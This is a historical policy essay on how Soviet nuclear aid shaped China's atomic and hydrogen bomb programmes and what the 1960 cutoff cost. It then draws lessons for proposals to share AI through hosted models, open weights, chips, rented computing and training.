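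American analysts had therefore understood that the plutonium reactor was delayed, or at least that China was short of plutonium, but not why. The Second Ministry had stopped work on the plutonium route to speed up uranium enrichment, while the analysts reasoned as if China would pursue both at a steady pace. The ministry had also managed to run the Lanzhou enrichment plant without the Soviet specialists who installed it.

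The United States had also considered stopping the programme by force. William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, said after Kennedy's death that the president had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" against China over the test-ban treaty, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Kennedy's administration studied joint action with the Soviet Union. But a State Department study of October 1963, published by the National Security Archive, judged that a Chinese bomb would be useful mainly as a deterrent against attack on China's own territory. By October 1964 President Johnson and his advisers had decided against a confrontation because, Burr and Richelson explain, they thought the United States could live with a nuclear-armed China and did not want a crisis just before a presidential election.

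### The hydrogen bomb and the layer cake

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and uses an atomic bomb to start the reaction. Liu Jie, by then minister of the Second Ministry, began thinking about one while work on the atomic bomb was still at an early stage. When the head of the Soviet expert team visited the ministry, Liu asked him how the two kinds of bomb differed in principle. None of the answers satisfied Liu, and he concluded that the Soviet Union would not share this technology.

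He did not want to distract the Ninth Institute, so he and Qian Sanqiang set up a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy in December 1960. It started with a few theorists and grew to nearly 40. The physicist Yu Min joined in January 1961 and became its leading figure. China began research on the hydrogen bomb four months after the last Soviet specialists left and almost four years before it had an atomic bomb.

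The Ninth Institute began its own work on the hydrogen bomb in 1963, after finishing the atomic design, with Peng Huanwu in charge. It started from the Soviet "layer-cake" design, tested in August 1953, in which layers of fusion fuel and uranium surround an atomic bomb's core. This design is much more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb, but most of its energy still comes from fission. The model Peng had was missing some data, and he had to find replacements.

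How he got it is still unknown. According to Zhang, who relies on the memoirs of a former deputy minister, the Soviet Union promised in the 1957 agreement to give China a sample of a layer-cake bomb as well as information about the atomic bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet orders of 1958, which confined the lecturers to the 1951 atomic design. Zhang mentions another possibility, which seems likelier. In 1958 Soviet experts helped to design a plant at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, to make the fusion fuel for such a bomb. They would have had good reason to explain what the fuel was for, and they could easily have given an incomplete account of the bomb.

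Peng's group studied the model for about a year and found that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. Making it bigger added weight and yield, but fusion still supplied too little of the energy. In January 1964 the institute (soon to become the Ninth Academy) started again. Its theorists searched foreign publications for hints of how others had done it. With special permission, they took every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and read through them. The only sentence they found on the principle credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea but did not explain it.

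After the October 1964 test, the pressure to build a hydrogen bomb increased. Zhou Enlai asked Liu Jie when it would be ready, and Liu said three to five years. Zhou thought five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In January 1965 the ministry merged Yu Min's group with the academy's theorists, and in February it set 1968 as the date for a test. The merged team tried several approaches in the first half of 1965, all of which failed. It also returned to the layer cake, which Peng had already ruled out, because nobody had anything better. In July the leadership settled for a large layer-cake bomb that an aircraft could carry, as a first step.

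In September 1965 Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use its computers, and worked in shifts around the clock for nearly a hundred days. Their official task was to improve the layer-cake bomb. Yu realized why it performed so poorly while lecturing to his younger colleagues about the problem. The group got another clue when a programmer entered one number wrong and the computer predicted an explosion of three megatons. By early November Yu had outlined a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel, and the first calculations supported the design.

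Liu Xiyao, a deputy minister, adopted the new design as the main plan in December 1965 and kept the large layer-cake bomb as a reserve. On 9 May 1966 a Chinese bomber dropped a smaller layer-cake bomb, which yielded 220 kilotons. The test confirmed the limits of the design and let the theorists check their fusion fuel calculations, which they had based on foreign data, against a real explosion. The Soviet model therefore did not lead to the hydrogen bomb, but it was of some use as an experiment. It had taken up most of a year in 1963-64 and much of the work in 1965.

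China successfully tested a reduced version of the two-stage bomb on 28 December 1966. The designers kept its yield to 122 kilotons because they wanted to prove the principle and limit the fallout. A full-scale bomb of about 3.3 megatons followed on 17 June 1967, using materials they had set aside for the large layer-cake bomb, which they no longer needed to build. Zhang counts two years and two months from China's first atomic test to the December test, the shortest interval among the first five nuclear powers. The 32 months to the June test would also be the shortest. The United States had taken just over seven years, the Soviet Union about six and Britain five, though for at least part of that time all three had worked without knowing that a practical hydrogen bomb was possible.

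## How many years the aid saved and the cutoff cost

China exploded its first atomic bomb nine years and nine months after Mao decided to build one, and about four years and two months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home. Historians have used these dates both to credit the Soviet Union with the Chinese bomb and to argue that its help hardly mattered. They often merge two questions: when China would have tested a bomb without Soviet aid, and when it would have tested one if the aid had continued after 1960. The aid could have saved China many years even if the cutoff caused little delay, because the most useful help might already have arrived.

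### China and the other early nuclear powers

Counting from the date when each country's leaders approved a weapons programme, China took much longer than the four countries that tested before it.

| Country | Decision | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
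| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months |

How long a country took to build a bomb depends heavily on the starting date chosen, which is debatable. Pierre Mendès France, the French prime minister, held his meeting on the bomb only twenty days before Mao held his, and France tested four years and eight months before China. But France had founded its atomic energy commission in 1945 and had committed itself to building plutonium reactors before the ministers met. Counted from 1945, the French bomb took more than fourteen years. China decided on a bomb first and then looked for physicists, so the interval from Mao's meeting includes years of groundwork that the interval from the French meeting leaves out.

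The other latecomers had outside help too. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, several French scientists had worked on the Anglo-Canadian reactor project, and the Soviet Union had spies. Zhang Guangxiang argues in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* that foreign experience, known mainly from intelligence reports, was as essential to the Soviet bomb as state support and the scientists' own work. The histories of these countries therefore don't show how long a poor country with few physicists would need by itself.

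China tested its first bomb four years and two months after the recall, close to the four years the Soviet Union took from August 1945. But by August 1960 China already had most of an enrichment plant and several hundred people trained to run it.

### Soviet and Chinese versions

Soviet and Russian accounts usually rate the aid highly and the damage from the cutoff as slight. For example, on 3 October 1964 Aiichiro Fujiyama, a visiting former Japanese foreign minister, asked Khrushchev whether China could explode a bomb. According to Ichikawa, who draws on Negin and Smirnov, Khrushchev replied that Chinese scientists had seen how the Soviet side worked, and added, "We provided them with the equipment for producing nuclear fuel." Shen and Xia, citing the Soviet minutes, report that he also claimed Moscow had kept no secrets.

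Moscow had in fact kept some secrets, above all the porous barriers. Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate, because Beijing was accusing him of breaking his word and he stood to gain from appearing a generous ally. But he was also admitting that he had helped to arm a country that had become hostile, and this makes the core of his statement more believable. He was also following China's progress closely. According to Cui and Wang, Moscow heard from foreign diplomats in August 1963 that China would soon have a bomb, and on 13 January 1964 Khrushchev remarked that the Chinese were very close. Lanzhou made its first weapon-grade uranium the next day.

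*60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Russian state-media article published in English by SpaceDaily, goes further and presents the 1960 recall as too late to delay China seriously, because China had by then trained about 6,000 specialists with Soviet help. Shen and Xia give the same number for the whole workforce of the institute at Tuoli, so the article probably counts all of the institute's staff as specialists.

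Negin and Smirnov state that the bomb designers' mission "had done almost everything." They cannot have meant that China almost had a bomb, because work at Lanzhou had only just begun when the designers left in August 1958.

Ichikawa uses the nuclear ministry's two 1954 letters to argue against the Chinese story of self-reliance. The letters show that influential people in Moscow wanted to be generous, but were written before any equipment reached China. His evidence for what China received comes mostly from Negin and Smirnov and from the official Chinese history itself.

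That official history has the opposite bias. Its preface, which Ichikawa translates in a note, dedicates the book to the industry's builders and "their brave struggle with their own blood and sweat". The history calls the Soviet aid inadequate but also describes the recall as a heavy blow. Losing inadequate aid would be a heavy blow only if that aid had left China with half-built plants that it could not finish without Soviet parts. This happened to nine of the thirty projects, though not to Lanzhou.

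Chinese historians have since moved somewhat away from the official position. Cui and Wang, in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still conclude that Moscow never truly supported the Chinese bomb and that China made it by its own efforts, but they call it undeniable that Soviet civilian aid laid the foundation for the bomb. Shen and Xia go furthest, writing that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, or got such aid from any other country. In their view, the cutoff slowed the work but may have strengthened Mao's determination.

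### The claim of fifteen years

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least fifteen years. The essay takes this claim from a 2009 article by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng and cites it only to rebut it. Cui and Wang give the figure as "at least 10-15 years" and trace it to two Russian works, a 1999 book on nuclear non-proliferation by Roland Timerbaev, a retired ambassador, and a 2017 volume of a history of China by Sergei Tikhvinsky, a Soviet diplomat and China scholar.

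The estimate can therefore be traced to a diplomat's book published thirty-five years after the 1964 test. Neither the essay nor Cui and Wang give a calculation behind the number. The essay also omits the lower end of the range, which makes a loose estimate look firmer. Without the aid, China would have tested in 1974 if the saving was ten years, and in 1979 if it was fifteen.

The higher figure resembles a forecast that some of the Soviet specialists made as they left. Song Renqiong remembered them calling the withdrawal a devastating blow and predicting that China would still have no bomb in twenty years, or by 1980. Both the figure and the forecast may reflect the low opinion of Chinese industry that Soviet officials had held since the early 1950s. The forecast was wrong by nearly sixteen years, which is a reason to distrust Soviet estimates of how Chinese engineers would manage alone,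 though it does not disprove the claim about what China would have done with no aid.

### China with no aid

China's plutonium program is the best available guide to how fast its engineers could work without Soviet help. They did most of the work after the Soviet specialists left, and China tested a device containing plutonium eight years and four months after that departure.

A programme with no Soviet aid would have had to train most of its staff before starting. Its chemists would not have practised on plutonium at Tuoli, and its engineers would have had no Soviet preliminary design for the reactor. But it would not have put money and people into Lanzhou, and it would have given plutonium first priority from the start. These differences partly cancel out, so a first test in about 1968 is a reasonable guess for a programme that went well.

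Even with the Soviet machines at Lanzhou to copy, China did not get a second diffusion plant running until about 1970. Without those machines, it probably could not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb before the early 1970s.

Politics might have added more delay. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and the professions, began in 1966. According to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, Nie Rongzhen learned that fanatics in the army were persecuting scientists in one of the programme's departments, and he had to go there to stop them. By then the scientists had given China a bomb. If they had still had no bomb after eleven years, Nie would have found it harder to protect them.

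Soviet aid probably saved China four to ten years, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. This supports Shen and Xia's claim that without the aid China would not have tested a bomb in 1964, though they do not say it would never have built one. The Russian claim of at least fifteen years assumes that Chinese engineers would have needed another decade for work they did during a famine and the first years of the Cultural Revolution.

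Liu and Liu seem to disagree, since several writers credit them with the view that China could have tested by itself in 1964 or 1965. But the sources report this view differently. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites them as concluding that China was still on course for a test in 1964-65 after the Soviets left (which it dates to June 1959, a year too early), and treats this as proof that China had not depended on the aid. Cui and Wang report a broader claim, that China was able to build the bomb by its own strength in those years. The first version is almost certainly true, since China did test in 1964, but China had already received the machines for Lanzhou when the Soviets left. It therefore does not support the idea that China would have tested in 1964 without them.

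The American weapons veterans Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim that Klaus Fuchs gave a leader of the Chinese programme a detailed tutorial on the Nagasaki bomb. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union inside the American bomb project, left a British prison in June 1959. Reed and Stillman also say that Moscow freely shared its stolen atomic secrets with Mao. A historian writing on the blog Frog in a Well objected to the word "freely", noting considerable Soviet resistance to full cooperation.

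Chinese theorists also spent most of a year rechecking one figure from the Soviet lectures, which they would hardly have done if Fuchs, who had worked on the Nagasaki bomb, had recently given one of their leaders a full account of it. So the tutorial either never happened or was much less detailed than Reed and Stillman believe.

### China with continued aid

By the estimate in the 1959 letter, China could have produced fissile material in June 1961 at the earliest. China took nine months to go from its first weapon-grade uranium to a test. At that pace, with Soviet help, it could have tested in about March 1962, two years and seven months before it did.

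That is probably close to the longest delay the cutoff could have caused. New diffusion plants often start late, and the first Soviet one had serious trouble producing bomb-grade uranium. The famine would have slowed the work even if the Soviet engineers had stayed. The test site was not ready until the spring of 1964, so if China could not have built it any faster, the cutoff delayed the first test by only about six months. But China could probably have finished the site sooner if a bomb had been ready, so the delay was most likely between one and two years.

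Nearly all of that delay came from the recall of Soviet experts in 1960 and the end of deliveries. Lanzhou was the last major part of the programme to be ready, and its staff had to finish it without Soviet help. The Soviet refusal to supply a prototype bomb, though the more famous grievance, probably delayed the first test very little or not at all, because the Chinese design was ready before the uranium.

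The promised prototype might also have been less useful than it sounds. The lecturers of 1958 had explained a 1951 design, and both bombs the Soviet Union tested in 1951 used plutonium, one of them together with uranium. If the prototype followed one of those designs, Chinese engineers could have learned from its explosives and electrical equipment, but they would still have had to design a new core for the uranium from Lanzhou.

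All this assumes that the Soviet Union would have kept its promises at the agreed pace. Cui and Wang write that in early 1959 Moscow informally told its nuclear weapons specialists in China to delay their work with Chinese colleagues. They do not identify the document behind this claim, but it is consistent with Nie's complaint that control tightened after the middle of 1958. If Khrushchev had not recalled the specialists, Soviet help would probably have been slow and grudging, so the recall set China back less than this assumption implies.

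The recall may also have made Chinese leaders work harder. If Soviet engineers had still been in charge at Lanzhou, Chinese leaders might not have set up a special commission under Zhou Enlai or fed the plant's workers during a famine. Shen and Xia are rightly cautious on this point, because Mao had wanted his own bomb since at least 1955 and had said then that China could succeed without help. It is hard to tell how much of the later effort came from anger at Moscow and how much would have happened anyway once the famine eased.

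### Does foreign help speed a programme up?

Political scientists disagree about whether countries that receive nuclear aid get the bomb sooner. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that they do. He concentrates on sensitive aid, which includes help with bomb design, supplies of weapon-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. A country that gets such aid can "leapfrog" stages of design and gain tacit knowledge from people who have already made the mistakes.

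Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, thinks that how a state manages its scientists matters far more. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he argues that programmes succeed when leaders respect the scientists' professional autonomy and fail when leaders interfere. In his view, foreign technology does little for a badly run programme and can make it worse if imports replace home-grown skill. Alexander Montgomery developed the argument about aid in the essay *Stop Helping Me*, arguing that nuclear assistance can impede a programme because the recipient comes to rely on equipment that its own people don't understand well enough to run or repair.

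Libya fits the second argument. It bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and a bomb design, originally Chinese, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and gave them up in 2003 without having enriched uranium on any useful scale.

China's experience fits parts of both arguments. At Lanzhou it did not have to invent a diffusion machine, as Kroenig would expect, and the plant's operators learned from people who had run such plants. But Soviet help could also mislead, as the incomplete layer-cake model did for most of a year. The nine projects that stopped in 1960 are the clearest cases of dependence, because their managers had planned around Soviet equipment and had no substitute.

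China avoided Libya's fate mainly because it used the staffing order of April 1956 and the diffusion laboratory in Beijing to build up its own staff while it imported equipment. Good management also helped. Nie drew up the "Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work", which protected scientists from political interference, and later wrote that relations between the party and intellectuals improved "as never before". He was praising his own policy, so his claim deserves some skepticism.

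*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* relies on Hymans to explain China's success, and overstates the case by claiming that the programme never had Soviet-style arbitrary deadlines and last-minute rushes. The cleaning of the main building at Lanzhou in December 1959 was such a rush. The aim was to make use of the Soviet engineers before they left, which shows that Chinese managers thought of foreign help as temporary.

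Cui and Wang suggest that Khrushchev expected aid to make China more dependent on the Soviet Union and to give Moscow control over the pace of the nuclear programme. They concede that this is an inference, because the documents that could settle his motives remain closed. If they are right, the plan failed because the Soviet Union supplied too much that it could not take back.

### What outlasted the cutoff

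The cutoff affected each form of Soviet aid differently. The table ranks the forms from most to least durable.

| Form of aid | What China still had after August 1960 | What it did about the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | All of them | Nothing to replace, and they trained others |
| Installed plant | Buildings and machines | Took three and a half years to make weapon-grade uranium at Lanzhou |
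| Documents | An uncertain part | Listed what was missing and reworked it |
| Continuing supplies | Whatever had already arrived | Made its own uranium hexafluoride within about six months, in small amounts |
| Undelivered goods | Nothing | Designed its own bomb |

Trained people rank first because Moscow could not take back their knowledge, and they could teach it to others. This was also true of scientists trained in the West, such as Deng Jiaxian and Peng Huanwu, whose education remained useful to the bomb program despite the Western embargo. The main threat to trained people came from the Chinese government, which sent physicists into rural exile in 1957.

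Installed plant lasted almost as well, but it wore out, and it needed skilled people before it could produce anything. That was true even of Lanzhou, the most valuable single item the Soviet Union supplied. The Soviet Union also knew where every site in the nuclear complex was because it had helped to build the complex, as the Nuclear Museum points out. Chinese leaders later saw this as a drawback of foreign-built plants, and when China came to fear an attack, it built a new, secret weapons design centre at Zitong, in Sichuan.

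Documents were less dependable. The departing specialists took or burned some of them, and the notes from the 1958 lectures contained at least one wrong figure. Documents also rank below people because even the drawings China kept were of little use to anyone who lacked the skill to work from them.

Supplies were the easiest form of aid to withdraw because they stopped as soon as Moscow decided to stop them. The nine abandoned projects show how much damage that could do. But China could replace some supplies fairly quickly, as it did with uranium hexafluoride. The damage depended on whether China had people who could make a substitute.

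The prototype bomb and its drawings, which never left the Soviet Union, saved the least time. The promise of them may even have done some harm, because the Ninth Institute, set up to study the Soviet material, did not begin its own theoretical work until early 1960.

Several kinds of evidence could change this order. Staff records from Lanzhou would show how many of the 595 key workers with some Soviet-assisted training were still there when the first machines started in April 1963. If most had left, the machines mattered more than the training, and installed plant should move to the top. An inventory of the barriers would show whether the plant started with a full Soviet set or needed Chinese replacements before 1964. If it needed replacements, installed plant should move down, closer to supplies. Documents could move up if Chinese archives hold complete Soviet operating manuals among the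 papers that sympathetic specialists left behind. Comparing the Chinese bomb of 1964 with the Soviet designs of 1951 would show how much the 1958 lecturers gave away. If the explosive shell and its firing system closely matched the Soviet ones, those three weapon designers, using a diagram, conveyed more in a few weeks than Chinese accounts credit them with.

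## What the case suggests about AI access that can be withdrawn

When Moscow ended its aid, China kept the people it had trained and the machines it had installed, but lost further supplies and never received the bomb it had been promised. The case is relevant to proposals by several AI researchers that the countries leading in AI share its benefits with other countries in return for commitments, usually on safety. Much of what they propose to share is revocable access, which the supplier can end.

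*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what the leaders in AI could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money earned from them. It suggests that the United States could offer a bargain like Atoms for Peace, its civilian nuclear programme of the 1950s, and make access depend on joining safety agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats sharing AI resources as a way to get countries that are behind in AI to sign a treaty. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay written from an American perspective, suggests giving allies monitored access to private models if they act to stop weaponised AI from spreading.

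Dennis and colleagues see two dangers for the recipients. A country could come to depend on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the supplier could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopted certain policies. The supplier could also break its promise, leaving a country that had planned around the benefits worse off than before. The nine Chinese projects that stopped in 1960 for lack of Soviet equipment illustrate the second danger, though this comparison is an inference from the history that Dennis and colleagues do not make.

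How much a recipient would lose depends on the form of access:

| Form of access | What the supplier can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's computers | All further use, at once | Past answers, and anything built from them |
| Downloadable model | Later versions | A working model |
| Exported chips | New chips, repairs and updates | The installed chips |
| Rented computing power | All further use | Models already trained on it |
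| Trained staff | Further teaching | What they know, if they stay |

### Models on the supplier's computers

Most people use the strongest AI models over the internet. The model runs in the supplier's data centre, and the customer sends requests through a website or an API, which lets the customer's own software send them. The customer never holds the model, so the supplier can cut off access at any time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also lists milder controls: filtering the answers, monitoring how customers use the model, slowing it down, or offering one that is one to three generations old. Moscow did something similar when it shared only its 1951 bomb design and told lecturers what they could discuss, but it had to rely on each lecturer to obey.

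AI suppliers already refuse to serve whole countries. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria. That September Anthropic, which makes Claude, also stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever they operated. People in an excluded country can disguise their location, but a large company would find that hard to do for long.

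A customer who loses access to a model keeps the code, translations and analyses it has already produced. A developer can also use a strong model's answers to a large number of questions to train its own model to answer similarly, a method called distillation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) noted that companies may limit API access to prevent such imitation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. A supplier that notices distillation can end the customer's access but cannot retrieve the answers.

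Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, resembles what Chinese theorists did with their notes from the 1958 bomb lectures, which gave them some results but not the full design. As in China, the developer can use the answers only if it already has skilled people. It also needs a lot of computing power. A country that uses a foreign model only to run its public services learns how to use the model but little about how to build one.

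*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led project that could share its models with partner countries in two ways. Users could reach a model directly through an API, or the project could transfer a complete copy to a licensed organisation in the partner country, which would serve local users. The proposal calls for security strong enough to resist spying by other states, but that would do little to stop the partner's own government from keeping the copy after a quarrel, as China kept the machines at Lanzhou.

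### Downloadable models

Training an AI model produces its weights, a large file of numbers that determines how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish their weights, and Dennis and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a capability that has spread this way or effectively restrict its use.

Published model weights are harder to withdraw than anything the Soviet Union gave China except knowledge. Diffusion machines wear out, and China needed years to build a second plant, but anyone can copy a file exactly. However, the recipient gets only the released version, and must either improve it with its own staff, data and computing power or wait for the next release.

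Free models also limit what a supplier gains by cutting off a hosted one, because the customer can switch to the best downloadable alternative and lose only the difference in quality. Dennis and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones, but warned that rising training costs could change this. The research firm Trivium China (2026) wrote in April that Chinese models, many of which are open, had stayed relatively close to the American frontier. If that is right, a threat to withdraw an American model is weaker than it seems, at least for tasks that open models handle well, though it is still strong for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

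The American government has also tried to control weights. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put advanced model weights under export control for the first time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew it in November 2026. Export controls can only work before the weights leave the developer, much as Khrushchev could keep the prototype bomb only because the railway cars had not left.

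### Exported chips

Training and running large models takes specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. A supplier can refuse to sell more chips or repair those it has sold, but the installed chips keep working.

Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* reports a case from December 2026. Scientists at Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, built a model for analysing satellite images and wrote in a July 2025 paper that they had trained it on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Washington put the chip under export control in 2023. Before then Nvidia could legally sell it to commercial customers in China but not to the military, and it is unclear when the scientists' chips were bought. Chang Guang also sold a satellite to Iran's Revolutionary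 Guard, which used it to watch American bases.

The headline claims more than the evidence shows. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that the satellite and the model are separate products, and nobody has shown that the satellite used AI at all. China's Foreign Ministry denied the reports linking its satellites to Iranian strikes. The better-established part of the story is that a company trained a model with military uses on a handful of controlled chips. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* adds that such a model can be copied and passed to other countries, and that systems that track hardware can't follow it.

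Suppliers might one day be able to revoke the use of chips they have already sold. Dennis and colleagues discuss building controls into future chips that the supplier or a regulator could adjust after sale, though they say this needs much more research. The Soviet Union had no such control over the machines at Lanzhou. But a government that knew the chips had such controls would have a good reason not to buy them.

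In April 2026, according to Trivium China, Beijing was refusing to let in Nvidia's H200 chip, which the company was willing to sell. Nvidia wanted payment in advance with no refunds, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese party newspaper, called these terms unfair when American policy was so unpredictable. Trivium China called the refusal a huge mistake, because Chinese AI companies were short of computing power and earned roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals did.

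Chinese leaders in the 1950s also distrusted foreign supply, but they still took the Soviet machines for Lanzhou. By that precedent, China should have bought the H200s and kept developing its own chips. But in 1956 no Chinese factory made diffusion machines, so buying them hurt nobody at home, whereas in 2026 Chinese chip companies needed customers.

### Rented computing power

Companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese company train models on them over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes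 a Stand*, a podcast interview with two former White House officials, estimates that two-fifths of China's AI computing power came through this loophole.

Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere outside the United States have needed an American licence to give Chinese companies, or those of some other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use for chips. One H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Chris McGuire, one of the two former officials, says training or running the most advanced models takes thousands of chips and perhaps hundreds of thousands. A Chinese company could presumably rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, but it could not easily combine them for one large training run.

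The 16 chips Chang Guang used score about 5,000 each, or 80,000 together, less than 1 per cent of the limit. The rule could therefore slow the largest Chinese models considerably without affecting a small, specialised one like Chang Guang's.

The rule also applies to chips that American companies sold long ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if it starts serving restricted customers with chips it already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that providers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Training or supplying models for these customers also requires a licence.

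Washington has a hold over chips already in third countries because the companies that own them want to buy more. An operator that breaks US export rules risks losing future supplies, so the threat works for as long as Nvidia's next chips are worth having. The Soviet Union never had this kind of hold over equipment in China. By 1960 Khrushchev had stopped all assistance at once, so he had no future deliveries left to withhold.

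The gap in the rule that most worries McGuire is that it does not apply inside the United States. He expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to northern Virginia until Washington changes this. He also expects smugglers to move to other countries now that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences. Chips in Virginia are easier to cut off than chips in Malaysia, because American authorities can act on them directly. But by the time they do, a company may already have taken home what matters most, the model it trained on the rented chips.

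If ChinaTalk's estimate is right and China lost all its rented computing power, the same work would take about two-thirds longer on the computing power it had left. Investors took the prospect seriously. Hong Kong's technology share index fell 13 per cent in two weeks, led by Alibaba, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Some of that fall may reflect a spying scandal at Megaspeed, the Singapore company from which Alibaba had rented computing power.

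Dennis and colleagues suggest that access to computing would be harder to withdraw if several countries pooled their computers, as European countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN. The closest parallel in the Soviet case is the joint institute at Dubna, which had eleven founding members. The theorist Zhou Guangzhao came home from there only in 1961, after Moscow had recalled its nuclear specialists from China. One person's dates are thin evidence, but they suggest that it was harder to shut a country out of a shared institution than out of a bilateral agreement.

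### Trained people

Dennis and colleagues also propose university partnerships, technical training centres and research grants to build AI skills in poorer countries. They mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has long supported training in nuclear energy, and a laboratory that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 are setting up in Nairobi for local developers. Graduates of such programmes would keep their skills even if the supplier closed the programme.

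Training was the most durable form of aid in the Chinese case, but it may be less durable in AI because a supplier can hire the people it has trained. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. China kept its physicists partly because the Central Committee could order them into nuclear work and hardly anyone could leave. Few governments today could or should do the same.

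AI researchers also depend more on equipment than bomb designers did. Deng Jiaxian's group designed an atomic bomb largely on hand-cranked calculators, but nobody can train a large model that way. Dennis and colleagues argue that skills, data and computing power are each much less useful without the others. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that several major studies call for international partnerships to widen access to both computing power and talent.

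### What a revocable promise can buy

A supplier that wants to keep its influence will prefer to host the AI model itself, while a recipient that fears a cutoff will want its weights, chips and training. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for "equitable and controllable access" to computing power, data, algorithms and chips, but those two aims are easy to reconcile only while the supplier and recipient are on good terms.

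*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, from sharing power, which shifts it. It suggests that ordinary benefits might not be enough to persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because China would fear that the United States could later break the agreement, keep the technology, and leave China with nothing to show for having stopped.

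Soviet experience supports that worry. Moscow's aid won Chinese support on disarmament for a while, but did not persuade China to stop pursuing its own bomb. A hosted model would be an even weaker inducement than Soviet aid was. If a country closed its own AI programme in exchange for API access, the supplier could end that access in a day, and the country would need years to rebuild its programme.

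As remedies, the essay proposes small steps that each side can reverse, such as China halting part of its AI development without dismantling it. It also suggests that the two sides agree in advance what happens if one of them breaks the agreement, and that they have a third party hold valuable assets as security. The 1957 agreement seems to have contained nothing like this, and the 1959 letter did not set out how Mao could still get the prototype bomb. An AI supplier that wanted a cutoff to change a recipient's behaviour would have to say beforehand which behaviour would trigger it and how the recipient could regain access.

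The author admits that these remedies could fail if one country got so far ahead in AI that it could break its promises with almost no consequences for itself. Khrushchev was never in that position with China, since he needed Mao's political support in 1957 and the two countries shared a long border.

### "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

Chinese leaders have drawn a lesson of self-reliance from the nuclear programme. In 1986 four leading scientists from the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite persuaded Deng Xiaoping to launch a state plan for advanced technology. In 1999 the government honoured 23 scientists for their work on these programmes, which it calls "Two Bombs, One Satellite". In April 2018, days after the United States barred its companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, President Xi Jinping said in Wuhan that China had built the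 bombs and the satellite under a foreign blockade by tightening its belt, and that it now had to drop its illusions and rely on itself.

Xi held this view before the chip controls. In a March 2013 speech quoted by Nikkei Asia (2026), he said that a country has to master core technology itself to be secure. In April 2025, according to SpaceDaily, he acknowledged that Chinese AI still had "gaps" and called self-reliance essential. Early in 2026, according to TechRadar (2026), he urged ministers to take a "whole-of-nation" approach to removing technical bottlenecks. The phrase means concentrating the state's resources on one goal, as Zhou Enlai's special commission did for the bomb.

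The history is more complicated than Xi's version. The Western embargo was real, but China also had five years of Soviet help and owed much to foreign training. Of the 23 scientists on its roll of honour, 18 had studied in North America or western Europe and one in the Soviet Union. These 19 had brought their education to China before anyone could cut it off, so they are better evidence that training lasts than that China was self-reliant.

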